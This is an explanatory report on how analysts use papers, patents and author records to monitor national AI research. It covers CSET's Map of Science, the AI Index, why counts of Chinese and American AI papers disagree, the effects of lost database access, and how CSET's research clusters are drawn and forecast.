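# Monitoring national AI research through papers, patents and authors

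## What can papers, patents and author records say about a country's AI research?

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, their authors and their citations (references from one paper to another). Governments and research institutes use it to follow artificial intelligence in other countries. An analyst in Washington or Canberra can estimate from public documents alone how much AI research China publishes, in which subjects, at which institutions and with which foreign partners. Patents show which inventions organisations want to own. Analysts can also use the names on papers and patents to track how researchers, as a group, move between countries and employers.

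Tracking papers, patents and author records is inexpensive, and it works even for countries that would not answer a questionnaire. But it covers only what people choose to publish, and companies and armed forces both have reasons to keep their AI results private.

### Who keeps count

Much of the public work comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET launched its free public platform, the Emerging Technology Observatory, in 2022. Its tools include a Map of Science, which sorts papers into clusters, a matching Map of Patents, and a dashboard of research, patenting and investment by country. According to the Observatory's *Documentation* for the Map of Science, people in universities, companies and government use the map to make decisions about research planning, technology policy and national security.

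Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) hosts the AI Index, a yearly survey of the whole field for general readers. The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and patents from PATSTAT, a European Patent Office database.

The Critical Technology Tracker has closer ties to government. Its owner, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), is a think tank that the Australian Government set up in 2001. ASPI's *Funding & Team* (2026) lists the funders of the tracker's first version as the US State Department, the Australian Government and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit. Since 2025 ASPI has sold access by subscription. The tracker ranks countries in 74 technologies by their number of papers among the most cited 10 per cent over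 a rolling five-year period. Digital Science, a research technology company, has a commercial database called Dimensions. Its chief executive, Daniel Hook, used the database for a report on China's rise in AI research, which the company announced in *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025).

Other studies count researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, launched its Global AI Talent Tracker in 2020. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the sample was 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) did the same for the 2022 meeting. Both editions treat the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as the country of origin. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China took over the series. Its September 2026 edition, the Carnegie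 Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025.

China has monitored foreign science in a comparable way for much longer. CSET traces the Chinese system to statutes dating from 1958 and estimates that it employs about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives, who work at every level of government and industry. CSET also says the system supported China's development of nuclear and other strategic weapons. Given that experience, China presumably has a fair idea of what other countries can learn from its own journals.

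### What a paper record contains

The Merged Academic Corpus, the combined database of scholarly publications behind CSET's trackers, has more than 280 million records, one for each paper. A full record gives the paper's title, abstract, year and authors, the institution each author names, the papers it cites and the later papers that cite it. It also gives the venue, which may be a journal, a conference or a server for preprints (papers that their authors post publicly before or without peer review). Some records name the funder. CSET's software then adds subject labels such as "artificial intelligence", but it can label only papers with an English title or abstract.

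Many records in the corpus are incomplete. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* reports that 21 per cent of articles have no author data, 25 per cent have no venue and about half have no abstract. Those figures cover every discipline, so the record for a recent AI paper in English is probably more complete than average.

The most important field here is the affiliation, the institution an author names on the paper. Trackers infer the country from this rather than from the author's nationality, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford adds to the American total. Software reads the raw text, such as "MIT, Boston, USA", and looks for a match in the Research Organization Registry, a public list of research institutions with a standard identifier for each. If it finds one, it copies the country from the registry. If not, CSET uses its own model, but 28 per cent of the distinct organisations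 in the corpus still have no country assigned. Author names also have to be matched to people. OpenAlex's *How it's built* describes a machine-learning process that uses co-authors, affiliations, topics and citations to determine whether "J. Smith" and "John A. Smith" are the same person.

An affiliation is tied to a paper rather than a person, so a professor who moves from Georgetown to Oxford remains a Georgetown author on the old papers and becomes an Oxford author on the new ones. Analysts rely on this change to see that researchers have moved. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAlex may infer a missing affiliation from the author's most recent publications. A researcher who joins a new laboratory but doesn't name it on a paper could therefore still be counted under the old employer.

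To measure a country's AI research output, analysts select papers by subject label and year, then count those with at least one author in the country. The AI Index counts a paper by two American authors and one Chinese author once for each country, while other trackers divide it between the countries, which is one reason national totals differ.

### What a patent record contains

According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, a patent document includes the applicant or assignee (in practice the owner), inventors, dates, classification codes, citations and priority data. The priority date is the day of the first filing anywhere and the closest of the dates to the invention itself.

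One invention can produce many patent documents. In many countries, the published application carries the code A and the granted patent the code B, according to WIPO's *Chapter 4 Counting Patent Data*, and an owner who wants protection abroad files again in each market. Analysts therefore count patent families, which group all the filings, in any country, that protect the same invention. The Map of Patents counts families using documents from 107 patent authorities. Analysts must also choose how to assign each family to a country, since the owner's headquarters, the inventors' addresses and the office of first filing can be in three different countries.

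### Measuring strength and noticing withdrawal

Most of these tools are built to measure a country's strength in open research, such as who publishes most, who gets cited and which subjects are growing. The published record suits that purpose reasonably well, as long as readers don't mistake research for capability. ASPI says its tracker measures the intensity of a country's research effort, not how advanced the country currently is in a technology.

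An analyst may also want to detect when research has left the open record or changed its purpose. Research is redirected when a state shifts a laboratory's staff or aims to a state priority, with or without secrecy, and classified when the state forbids its publication by law. Possible signs of either include fewer papers in a subfield, authors who switch topics together, or an institute that stops sending papers to international conferences.

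*Gauging impact with the Map of Science and bibliometrics* (2024), CSET's slides for research funders, says the Map was originally built for trend analysis and horizon scanning and is "not built to track individuals or labs". The Map shows the literature at a single moment, so it cannot trace how a field's membership has changed. CSET also tells users not to rely on it for classified research, trade secrets or commercially sensitive work. The Emerging Technology Observatory says it cannot know how much research never becomes public.

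The same records can still help in the search for withdrawn work. They can be turned into yearly counts for a subfield or a group of institutions, where a large enough withdrawal should show up as a drop. But gaps in the data affect this search far more than they affect a ranking. Years remain comparable if a fifth of the records lack an author every year, but if that share grows, the result looks just like a withdrawal. In the AI Index, the share of AI publications with no known country jumped to 39.3 per cent for 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in metadata. The American share fell by three percentage points in the same year, and some of that fall may be due to American papers losing their country label.

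Commercial secrecy, where a company withholds results so that competitors cannot use them, is even harder to distinguish from state secrecy, because both can keep the same kind of paper in the same subfields from being published.

### From the laboratory to the database

An example shows where delays and losses occur. Suppose that in January 2025 six researchers find a way to train a language model with a third less memory. Four of them work at a university in Wuhan and two at a software company in Shenzhen.

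Some research results are never published. A company may keep a result secret to use in a product, a military sponsor may classify it, or the student who ran the experiments may graduate and leave the draft on a laptop. Outside observers can't distinguish these cases from ones where there was no result.

Suppose instead that the company wants a patent. Its lawyers file in March 2025, before the paper is out, because in most countries an applicant who publishes first can lose the patent. That month becomes the priority date. GoldenCompass, in *Trend(time series) analysis contents scheme*, the help page of a patent-analysis service, gives 18 months from application as the usual wait before publication. WIPO's *Chapter 5 Datafields* puts the typical wait at 24 months from the original filing. Outsiders would therefore first see the application between September 2026 and March 2027, and any grant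 would probably come later. If the company withdrew the application before publication, or kept the method in-house and never filed, outsiders would see no application. Classified patents also exist, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the Map of Patents acknowledges, and the Map cannot account for them.

In April the team posts a preprint on arXiv, the server that most AI researchers use, and within days anyone can read it. This is the first public sign of the discovery, about three months after it was made. The company could have held the paper back for half a year or cut important details. The team could also have chosen a Chinese-language journal, where a Western tracker would probably miss the paper. The Merged Academic Corpus lacks many journals based in China. Earlier versions covered them better, until CSET and many other organisations outside China lost access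 to the sources. So an author who moves from an international conference to a Chinese journal can drop out of the count without having hidden anything, and a tracker can lose many Chinese papers even though Chinese scientists are publishing as before.

The team submits to NeurIPS in May, hears in September and presents in December. The conference rejects most submissions; in 2022 it accepted 25.6 per cent. If the paper is rejected, the preprint will still appear in the paper counts, but the talent studies will leave out all six authors unless they have another paper at the meeting. If it is accepted, they join the pool from which Carnegie China drew about two authors in five. Databases may still list the paper as a preprint for some time, because they are slow to add the conference. Stanford HAI cautions that this lag may distort the split between venues in the latest year. The lag could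 be mistaken for a move away from conferences.

The Merged Academic Corpus adds new data every week from sources that update anywhere from daily to quarterly, but the Emerging Technology Observatory warns that the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. If the software cannot match the Shenzhen company to a country, only the university links the paper to China, and if the university's name is also missing, the paper's country is recorded as unknown. If the team changes the title and rewrites the abstract for the conference, the software may also count the preprint and the conference paper as two separate works.

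Published totals appear even later. Reporting lag, the time between doing a piece of work and its appearance in a database, is long for the yearly tables. The AI Index of April 2026 covers papers and patents only through 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes the latest update to CSET's dashboard of research trends, which also stops at 2024. If the AI Index keeps to its schedule, the Wuhan paper will enter the national totals in spring 2027, more than two years after the discovery. If the office grants the patent in 2028, it will enter the count of granted AI patents in 2030.

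The same delay applies when papers stop appearing. If an order in January 2025 had forbidden the six to publish, an analyst who relied on the AI Index could not have noticed the missing paper before spring 2027. Someone who watched arXiv directly might have noticed within months that a whole laboratory had stopped posting papers, but would have had to work with raw affiliation data, unsettled publication venues, and no baseline for how often laboratories stop posting without such an order.

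## How are AI papers counted, and why do the counts disagree?

China published 17.8 per cent of the world's AI papers in 2024 and the United States 7.3 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) gives China 35.91 per cent and the United States 12.01 per cent for 2025. Both sets of figures come from the same catalogue, OpenAlex, but they differ because they follow different counting rules, not because China doubled its share in a year. Anyone who counts AI papers has to decide which papers are about AI, which databases and languages to include, how to divide a paper among its authors' countries, and what to do when the country is unknown.

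### What makes a paper an AI paper

The simplest method is a keyword search. An analyst lists terms such as "neural network" and counts every paper that uses one. Hung mentions Carchiolo and Malgeri, who searched the Scopus database for 18 keywords in a 2024 study. The results depend heavily on the list. Hung also cites Liu and colleagues, who compared several search strategies on the Web of Science database in 2021 and found that the resulting collections differed substantially in size and content.

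Other analysts rely on the database's own subject labels. Hung's figures come from OECD.ai, the AI observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which counts a paper if OpenAlex labels it "AI" or "machine learning". A paper on computer vision or speech recognition counts only if it also has one of those two labels. Digital Science's *Research on artificial intelligence* also uses labels but includes applied fields such as bioinformatics and theoretical and computational chemistry, where many papers involve no machine learning.

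CSET trains software to recognise AI papers, according to *Merged Academic Corpus*, a documentation page from its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Authors who post on arXiv tag their papers by subject, and arXiv's editors revise the tags where necessary. CSET trained a model on the titles and abstracts of these tagged papers, then ran it on the other papers in its corpus that date from 2010 or later and have an English title or abstract. CSET also counts as AI any paper that separate models identify as computer vision, robotics or natural language processing (software that handles human language). OECD.ai, by contrast, does not always count computer-vision papers as AI.

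The AI Index also uses a classifier, but it counts only AI papers within computer science. If a radiology journal published a paper about a neural network that reads chest X-rays, CSET would probably count it as computer vision. The AI Index might exclude it as medicine, and whether OECD.ai counted it would depend on OpenAlex's labels.

Classifiers make mistakes. ETO publishes test results for a classifier that identifies papers on AI safety. About 73 per cent of the papers it selected were relevant, and it found about 80 per cent of the relevant papers in the test. These errors largely cancel out, so the total would be about 9 per cent too high if the test papers were typical. A stable error has little effect on a trend. But if researchers adopt new vocabulary that the classifier doesn't recognise, it will miss more of their papers, and the count may fall while the research continues.

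Definitions also affect the total. The AI Index counts about 258,000 AI papers worldwide in 2024. A white paper by Fudan University, the Shanghai Institute of Scientific Intelligence and Nature Research Intelligence counts 273,900 in China alone, according to Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025). The white paper gives China 29 per cent of the world total, which implies about 944,000 papers worldwide. It emphasises AI in other sciences, so its definition is probably much broader.

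### Full and fractional counting

Analysts call the AI Index's method, one credit for each country on a paper, full counting. Fractional counting divides a single credit instead. Hung gives the example of a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France:

| Method | United States | China | France | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
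| Fractional counting by author | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Fractional counting by country | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

OECD.ai divides the paper by author, as in the second row. The paper could also be divided equally among the countries, however many authors each has, as in the third row.

Full counting shows how many papers a country took part in, while fractional counting gives a better idea of how much of the work it did. The choice matters most for countries that collaborate a lot with other countries. Suppose two countries each take part in 100 papers. The first writes all of them alone, while the second shares 50 of them equally with foreign partners. Both get 100 under full counting, but fractional counting gives the first country 100 and the second 75.

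The two methods also give different results when collaboration ends. If the Chinese author in Hung's example drops out and publishes nothing else, China loses a whole paper under full counting and a sixth of one under fractional counting. If the author instead publishes a separate paper alone, China's full count stays the same and its fractional count rises. According to Yicai, Chinese and US researchers co-wrote 12,200 AI papers in 2024, about 4 per cent of the Chinese total in the same white paper. Ending that collaboration completely would therefore change China's national total only modestly, though the effect could be large in a particular subfield.

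Authors with jobs in two countries are hard to count under either method. Hung notes that their credit depends on how OpenAlex processes the affiliations, which may vary from paper to paper.

### Comparing the national shares

Two more counts help explain the disagreement. ETO counted 459,932 AI papers for China and 261,681 for the United States from 2019 to 2024. Digital Science's 2025 report found that China's output in 2024 matched that of the US, UK and EU combined, according to Times Higher Education, although the article is titled *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*.

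| Source | Period | China | United States | Papers covered | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | English-language AI papers in computer science, including those with no known country | Full |
| Hung | 2025, provisional | 35.9% | 12.0% | Papers with an AI or machine-learning label and a known affiliation | Fractional |
| ETO | 2019–2024 | 25% | 14% | English-language papers that CSET's software selects | Full |
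| Yicai | 2024 | 29% | – | Probably includes much AI work in other sciences | – |
| Times Higher Education | 2024 | Equal to the US, UK and EU together | – | Digital Science's count | – |

Most of the gap between Stanford HAI's and Hung's figures comes from papers with no known country. The AI Index includes these papers in its 2024 total, where they make up 39.3 per cent. OECD.ai leaves them out, so Hung's percentages cover only the roughly 51 per cent of AI papers that have an affiliation. If the AI Index also left them out, China's share would be 29.2 per cent and the United States' share 12.0 per cent. This assumes that papers with no known country are distributed across countries like the others, which may not be true.

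The counts also cover different years. Hung puts China at 33.12 per cent in 2024, and the American growth rate in the same study implies a US share of about 11.2 per cent that year. A fairer comparison for 2024 is therefore 29 against 33 per cent for China, and 12 against 11 per cent for the United States. Fractional counting probably explains some of the remaining difference, because it favours countries that collaborate less, and Digital Science found that China relies less on collaboration than the United States, the UK or the EU. Different definitions of AI may explain the rest.

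Digital Science's result is close to the AI Index's, in which the United States and Europe together have 18.3 per cent of papers and China has 17.8 per cent. In Hung's figures for 2025, China is about a third ahead of the United States, the UK and the EU combined. ETO's 25 per cent is an average over six years in which Chinese output grew by 119 per cent and American output by 35 per cent, so it understates China's position at the end of the period.

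All of these sources put China first, and the three with figures for the United States give China between 1.8 and 3 times as many papers. This is good evidence that China publishes the most AI papers. Because the ratio varies by source, an analyst should never compare one source's figure for one year with another source's figure for the next.

A country's share of papers can change sharply even within a single source. In Hung's data, China's share fell from 28.66 per cent in 2010 to 17.02 per cent in 2015, then more than doubled by 2025. Hung does not establish a cause. A country's share can fall while its output grows, if other countries grow faster, and India's share rose from 3.55 to 8.23 per cent between 2010 and 2015. China's falling share was therefore not enough to show that its researchers were withdrawing from open publication. Hung also warns that figures for the same year can differ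 between downloads because OpenAlex revises its data.

### Who gets cited

Citation shares vary just as widely. Stanford HAI gives China 20.6 per cent of AI citations in 2024, Europe 19.5 per cent and the United States 12.6 per cent. Digital Science gives China more than 40 per cent of what it calls citation attention. For AI papers in top journals, Yicai reports that the United States has 42.9 per cent of citations and China has 40.2 per cent.

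Which country leads can depend on how selective the measure is. OECD.ai counts a paper as high-impact if its yearly citation rate is in the top quarter for the field. Among the 12 countries and blocs that Hung compares, China had about 48 per cent of these papers in 2025 and the United States had 13 to 14 per cent. But among the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, Stanford HAI found 46 with American authors and 41 with Chinese authors. In 2021 the figures were 64 and 33, so China has been catching up on this measure too.

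ETO and Hung's data rank the United States and China in opposite order on average citations per paper. ETO gives the United States 33.9 and China 22.3 for papers from 2019 to 2024. In Hung's data, China averages about 38 in 2025 and the United States about 15. If 2025 is the year of publication, 38 is hard to believe, because those papers had little time to be cited before Hung downloaded the data in early 2026. Faulty records may be inflating the Chinese average.

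### How a lost database can look like lost research

China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is the main Chinese database of academic work. East View, CNKI's overseas distributor, says on its *China Academic Journals* page that the collection has more than 60 million articles from over 10,000 journals and covers 99.9 per cent of the academic journals published in mainland China. Western databases contain only part of this literature.

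CSET used to include CNKI alongside Web of Science, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph, arXiv and Papers with Code. In a data brief, CSET said that it had added CNKI deliberately, and that its counts of AI research might therefore differ from those of other organisations. ETO now lists The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. CNKI and three of the large English-language sources are no longer on the list.

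To illustrate the effect of such a loss, suppose China publishes 1,000 AI papers a year, 300 of them only in journals that CNKI covers, and the rest of the world publishes 2,000. With CNKI, China has 33 per cent of the total. Without it, China has 700 papers and 26 per cent. If CSET recalculates all years without CNKI, China's figures will be lower throughout, but the trend will still be visible. If an analyst instead joins old figures for earlier years to new figures for later ones, the combined series will show a false 30 per cent drop in Chinese AI papers where the two sets meet.

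This mistake is easy to make because many people get the numbers second-hand. Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global trends, takes its series on AI papers from CSET. The website's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), last updated in October 2025, described "English- and Chinese-language scholarly publications" from 2015 to 2023, including books and theses. The website's newer *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), updated in April 2026, covers 2016 to 2024 and includes only items with an English title or abstract. The new description does not mention books or theses, and it includes a warning that many Chinese journals are missing.

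The change in wording does not show when the data changed. ETO's change log lists new data sources in November 2023, so the October 2025 description may already have been out of date. Whenever the data changed, an analyst who saved the old series and added 2024 from the new one could be mixing two collections.

China has also limited foreign access to CNKI. *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2023), a notice that the distributor East View later updated, lists what overseas subscribers could read and download again by April 2024, after Chinese regulators had restricted access. The list includes master's theses, doctoral dissertations, and Chinese and international conference proceedings. But in one CNKI product, seven of the ten subject series of dissertations still offered only abstracts and indexing. One of the seven, series I, covers electronics and information science, and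 therefore much of AI.

These limits reduce what outsiders can see, but they don't make the research classified. Students in China can still read a thesis that a foreign library cannot download. Restoring access for library readers does not put CNKI back into CSET's corpus, which requires machine-readable data on millions of papers.

When a database is lost, papers in Chinese journals usually disappear across many subjects and institutions at once, while Chinese papers at international conferences continue as before. An order to a few laboratories would more likely affect particular subfields, and it would also reduce the laboratories' English-language papers.

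### The fall in the UNIDO and Dongbi report

In July 2025 the investment and technology promotion office of the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and Dongbi Data, a company in Shenzhen, published a report on AI research from 2015 to 2024. Its yearly count fell from 17,074 papers in 2023 to 14,786 in 2024, a drop of 13 per cent. Some readers interpreted this as a change in research strategy. The report encouraged such readings by calling 2024 a period of "fluctuating adjustment" after a "mature peak", according to *报告解码近十年AI科研演进与产业脉动*, an article for People's Daily Online (Zhao, 2025).

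The count covers only a small part of AI research. Zhao puts the ten-year total at 96,961 papers, well under half of what the AI Index counts for 2024 alone. Peng writes in *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists* that the papers came from leading journals, such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and top conferences. The yearly figures almost certainly cover the whole world, since they fit a ten-year worldwide total of that size. A fall in them is therefore not evidence about China's strategy, or any other country's, without a breakdown by country.

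Incomplete data could explain the whole drop. The report came out six months after the end of 2024, and databases take much longer than that to add all of a year's papers. Counts of selected venues are especially likely to be too low, because until the database replaces "preprint" with the name of the conference, a broad count will include the paper but a count of top conferences will miss it. For a flat year to appear as a 13 per cent fall, the count would have had to miss about one paper in seven or eight. If these venues had really grown by 6.3 per cent, as AI papers did overall in the AI Index, it would have had to miss nearly one in five.

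The choice of conferences could have the same effect. ICCV, a large computer-vision conference, meets only in odd-numbered years, and ECCV, the European conference, meets in even-numbered years. If Dongbi included ICCV but not ECCV, the total would fall in 2024 even with perfect data. A boycott of a major conference could also lower the count without any change in research.

The report's figures on the term "deep learning" need similar caution. Zhao writes that growth in its use as a keyword slowed to 30 per cent in 2024, and presents this as a sign that progress through ever larger models is reaching its limits, but missing papers would also slow that growth. The earlier figures are puzzling too. Zhao gives an average growth rate of 217 per cent a year for 2018 to 2023. If compounded, that rate would multiply the count about 320 times over five years, yet the increase for the whole decade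 is only 84-fold.

Broader counts do not show a worldwide decline in AI papers in 2024. The AI Index, which had about a year longer to collect papers, shows growth, although it could miss a decline confined to the leading venues. Dongbi could settle the question by recounting the same journals and conferences. If the 2024 total has risen to the 2023 level or above, the fall came from late data.

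## How do CSET's research clusters work, and what can they detect?

CSET sorts the world's papers into research clusters, using an algorithm that groups papers that cite one another and have similar text. One cluster may be about soft robots and another about detecting forged photographs. The clusters help CSET see changes that a country's total number of AI papers can hide, such as one line of research disappearing while the total rises. The Map of Science displays about 91,000 clusters across all disciplines.

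In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (2020), Klavans, Boyack and Murdick trace the idea of research clusters to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn thought of science as the work of small communities of perhaps a hundred people who share a problem, and he suggested looking for these communities in citation links. Researchers at Leiden University first did this for millions of papers in 2012.

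### How CSET draws the clusters

CSET links related papers in a network, drawing on the more than 280 million publications in the Merged Academic Corpus, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO) documentation for the cluster data. Some links are citations. Others come from a language model that converts each title and abstract into a string of numbers, so that papers with similar text get similar numbers. CSET added these text links in December 2025. Before that, it used only citations, and some clusters mixed unrelated subjects because one paper happened to cite another, as ETO acknowledges in *Big changes to the Map of Science*.

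CSET next sets aside papers that are hard to place. A paper stays in if it is more than four years old and cites at least ten others. It also stays in if it is more than 1,000 days old, cites at least one paper and has been cited at least once. CSET then removes unstable links, which make the result vary a lot between runs of the algorithm.

The Leiden algorithm sorts the remaining papers into clusters. CSET dissolves any cluster with fewer than 50 papers and moves each of its papers to the remaining cluster it is most strongly connected to. It uses the same method to place the papers it had set aside. Clusters generally end up with hundreds of papers.

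Under the age rule, papers less than 1,000 days old don't affect cluster boundaries. The clusters that CSET drew in December 2025 therefore reflect research published before about the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. CSET has since added most of the literature on large language models to clusters whose boundaries are based on earlier research.

The 50-paper rule also removes a lot of detail. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the map, in which the algorithm produced about 224,000 clusters and only 126,915 had at least 50 papers. There was good reason to dissolve the smaller ones, which were noisy and changed from run to run. But a new or very specialised line of work with 40 papers cannot have its own cluster, and an analyst interested in sensitive research may care most about such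 work.

### What the algorithm maximises

The Leiden algorithm looks for the grouping with the highest modularity. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside clusters, minus the share expected if every paper kept its number of links but was linked to random papers. In a network with *m* links, a cluster with *L* internal links and a total of *k* link ends on its papers adds *L/m* − (*k/2m*)² to the modularity.

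Suppose papers A, B and C all link to one another, D, E and F do the same, and a single citation joins C to D. The network has seven links and therefore 14 link ends. The cluster ABC contains three of the links and seven of the ends, so it adds 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, to the score. DEF adds the same amount, for a total of 0.36. If all six papers form one cluster, the score is 0, because every link would fall inside the cluster even if the links were random.

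| Grouping | Modularity |
|---|---|
| ABC and DEF | 0.36 |
| AB and CDEF | 0.12 |
| All six papers together | 0 |
| Each paper alone | −0.17 |

Millions of papers can be grouped in far too many ways to check them all, so the algorithm searches from random starting points and may find a different answer each time. The resolution setting controls how large the clusters are. Rahkovsky and colleagues tried 20 values and kept the one that brought the average cluster closest to their target of several hundred papers. Object detection could therefore be one cluster or five, depending partly on the target size they chose.

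### Which clusters count as AI

Clusters don't come with a subject. On the Map of Science, a cluster appears under "artificial intelligence" if CSET's software classifies at least 10 per cent of its papers from the past five years as AI, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. Users can set a different threshold. In 2021 CSET looked at what different thresholds select:

| AI papers in the cluster | Clusters that belong to computer science | CSET's label |
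|---|---|---|
| 10–25% | 59% | Cross-disciplinary AI research |
| 25–50% | 82% | Cross-disciplinary research with significant AI contributions |
| 50–75% | 95% | Advanced AI research |
| 75–100% | 99% | Advanced AI research |

With a low threshold for the share of AI papers in a cluster, the analyst picks up work such as a social science cluster on how marketing affects consumers. A high threshold excludes almost everything outside computer science, although a medical cluster on recognising skin cancer in images had more than 50 per cent AI papers. Someone who wants to follow AI methods will probably prefer the 50 per cent threshold, which Rahkovsky and colleagues used. Military or medical applications are more likely to turn up at 10 per cent.

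CSET has since added labels for narrower subjects. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find papers on the development of large language models. The model summarised each paper in a sentence, then judged from the summary whether the paper was relevant. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, 88 per cent of the papers it selected were relevant, and it found all the relevant ones. For chip design and fabrication, the figures were 86 and 73 per cent. Because these labels apply to individual papers, an analyst can use them to count language-model research even where the clusters are out of date.

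Another Gemini model writes the title and summary of each cluster from its keywords, its main fields and the titles of its ten core papers. The Observatory checks a sample of these titles and summaries by hand but warns that some may contain invented details.

### Forecasting which clusters will grow

The Map gives every cluster a growth rating, which compares its growth over the past three years with that of other clusters. In 2021 CSET found 50,076 clusters that had grown by at least 8 per cent a year, and in 4,124 of those, more than a tenth of the papers were about AI. CSET also forecasts growth, because someone choosing what to study next needs a shorter list.

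Klavans and colleagues, who began the forecasts, call a cluster's growth exceptional if its share of the world's papers rises by at least 8 per cent a year until three years after the forecast. Because the world's output of papers grows by about 2 per cent a year, such a cluster publishes about 10 per cent more papers each year. The researchers measure growth from the year of the cluster's previous peak share, so a cluster that merely recovers from a slump does not qualify.

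Klavans and colleagues tested ten possible indicators on papers in the Scopus database and kept four:

- how recently the cluster reached its highest share
- how young its papers are
- whether the works it cites are becoming more recent
- how many of its papers appeared in 250 leading journals

Their accuracy benchmark came from FUSE, a programme to detect emerging technologies in English and Chinese publications. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran it from 2011 to 2017, and one of the three authors was FUSE's founding manager. The benchmark is based on storm forecasts made three days ahead, when about one warning in three is right and forecasters miss about half of the storms. With 100 storms, that means 50 correct warnings, 100 false alarms and 50 misses. The Critical Success Index divides the 50 correct warnings by the total of 200, which gives 25 per cent.

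The method beat this benchmark in six of nine broad fields, including computing. For 2014 it flagged about 258 computing clusters, of which about 111 grew exceptionally, and missed about 61 others that did, giving an index of roughly 35 per cent. A random choice would have been right about once in 19 attempts. Of the ten computing clusters with the highest scores, eight grew exceptionally, including the internet of things and software-defined networks.

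The method would probably do worse in real use. Klavans and colleagues made one and a half times as many forecasts as there were clusters that later grew, and nobody can know that number of clusters in advance. They also set the four indicators' weights using data that included the 2014 forecasts, although with only four weights and more than 160,000 observations this probably made little difference. The good results apply only to clusters with at least 20 papers in the forecast year. When smaller clusters were included, the index never reached 25 per cent.

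Rahkovsky and colleagues applied the formula to CSET's own corpus, where the links between papers were sparser. They made forecasts for three past periods and repeated each one on nine maps that differed only in their random starting point. The average index was 17 per cent for all clusters and 19 per cent for AI clusters, but the AI result ranged from 8 to 43 per cent, mainly because each run produced a different set of AI clusters. Different runs of the algorithm had looked almost identical by overall measures such as modularity, but that similarity gives little assurance to an analyst who follows a few dozen AI clusters.

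The formula did even worse over time. According to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, only about 10 per cent of the clusters the formula flagged grew as predicted. In the data ETO used to train a replacement, just under 9 per cent of clusters had extreme growth. If the rate was similar among the clusters the old formula was applied to, picking at random would have worked almost as well.

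The replacement is a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, such as past paper counts, the share of preprints and the number of international collaborations. ETO reports a large improvement. It trained the network on forecasts for 2015 to 2022 and tested it on a held-out fifth of the clusters. Those clusters came from the same years, so the test can't measure how well the network forecasts a year unlike those in its training data.

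The test may also have used information about the future. Klavans and colleagues warn that this can happen if later papers helped to define the clusters. For instance, a topic that was tiny in 2015 may have its own cluster today only because it grew afterwards. The first forecasts without this problem cover 2026 to 2028, and nobody can score them fully before 2029.

### A trial with defence experts

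CSET has also tested whether specialists learn anything new from clusters. For *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) started with papers by authors at US Department of Defense institutions, which were spread over 34,387 of the 85,643 clusters on the map at the time. They kept clusters in which at least half of the papers were about AI, a defence paper was central or highly cited, and researchers in other clusters often cited the work. They then showed the 17 resulting clusters to six people with experience of military AI.

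The experts hardly knew the research in one cluster, on detecting forged images, and thought it could matter for disinformation and clandestine operations. They also noticed that eight clusters on robots and navigation could together affect the Pentagon's plans for drones. The experts with the largest personal networks benefited least from the exercise, but it still directed attention to work that people might otherwise miss, which is the purpose of horizon scanning.

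Probasco and Schoeberl also noticed that large language models were missing from the list, although hardly any subject in AI was more prominent in 2024. They attribute the gap to the delay before discoveries show up as papers and clusters, and to their own selection criteria. At the time, CSET redrew the map every two years, and very new work could end up inside an older cluster. Since such a prominent subject can be missing, an analyst shouldn't conclude much from the absence of a more obscure one.

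### Clusters and experts' topics

Clusters also may not match what researchers consider a single subject. Rahkovsky and colleagues looked at 1.6 million review articles, in which specialists survey the literature on a subject. On average, only 24 per cent of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. Some of the others are probably background reading from neighbouring fields, but what specialists consider one subject clearly extends well beyond one cluster. They also warn that a topic such as autonomous ground vehicles may be split between several clusters, some growing and some not.

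Bascur, Verberne and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Which topics are best represented by science maps?*, using the Leiden algorithm to cluster 2.9 million biomedical papers to which the US National Library of Medicine had already assigned topics. For each topic, they selected the clusters with the most papers on it until these covered a given share of the topic's papers. They then measured purity, the proportion of papers in those clusters that were on the topic. If it takes clusters containing 5,000 papers in total to capture 500 papers on a topic, the purity is 10 per cent.

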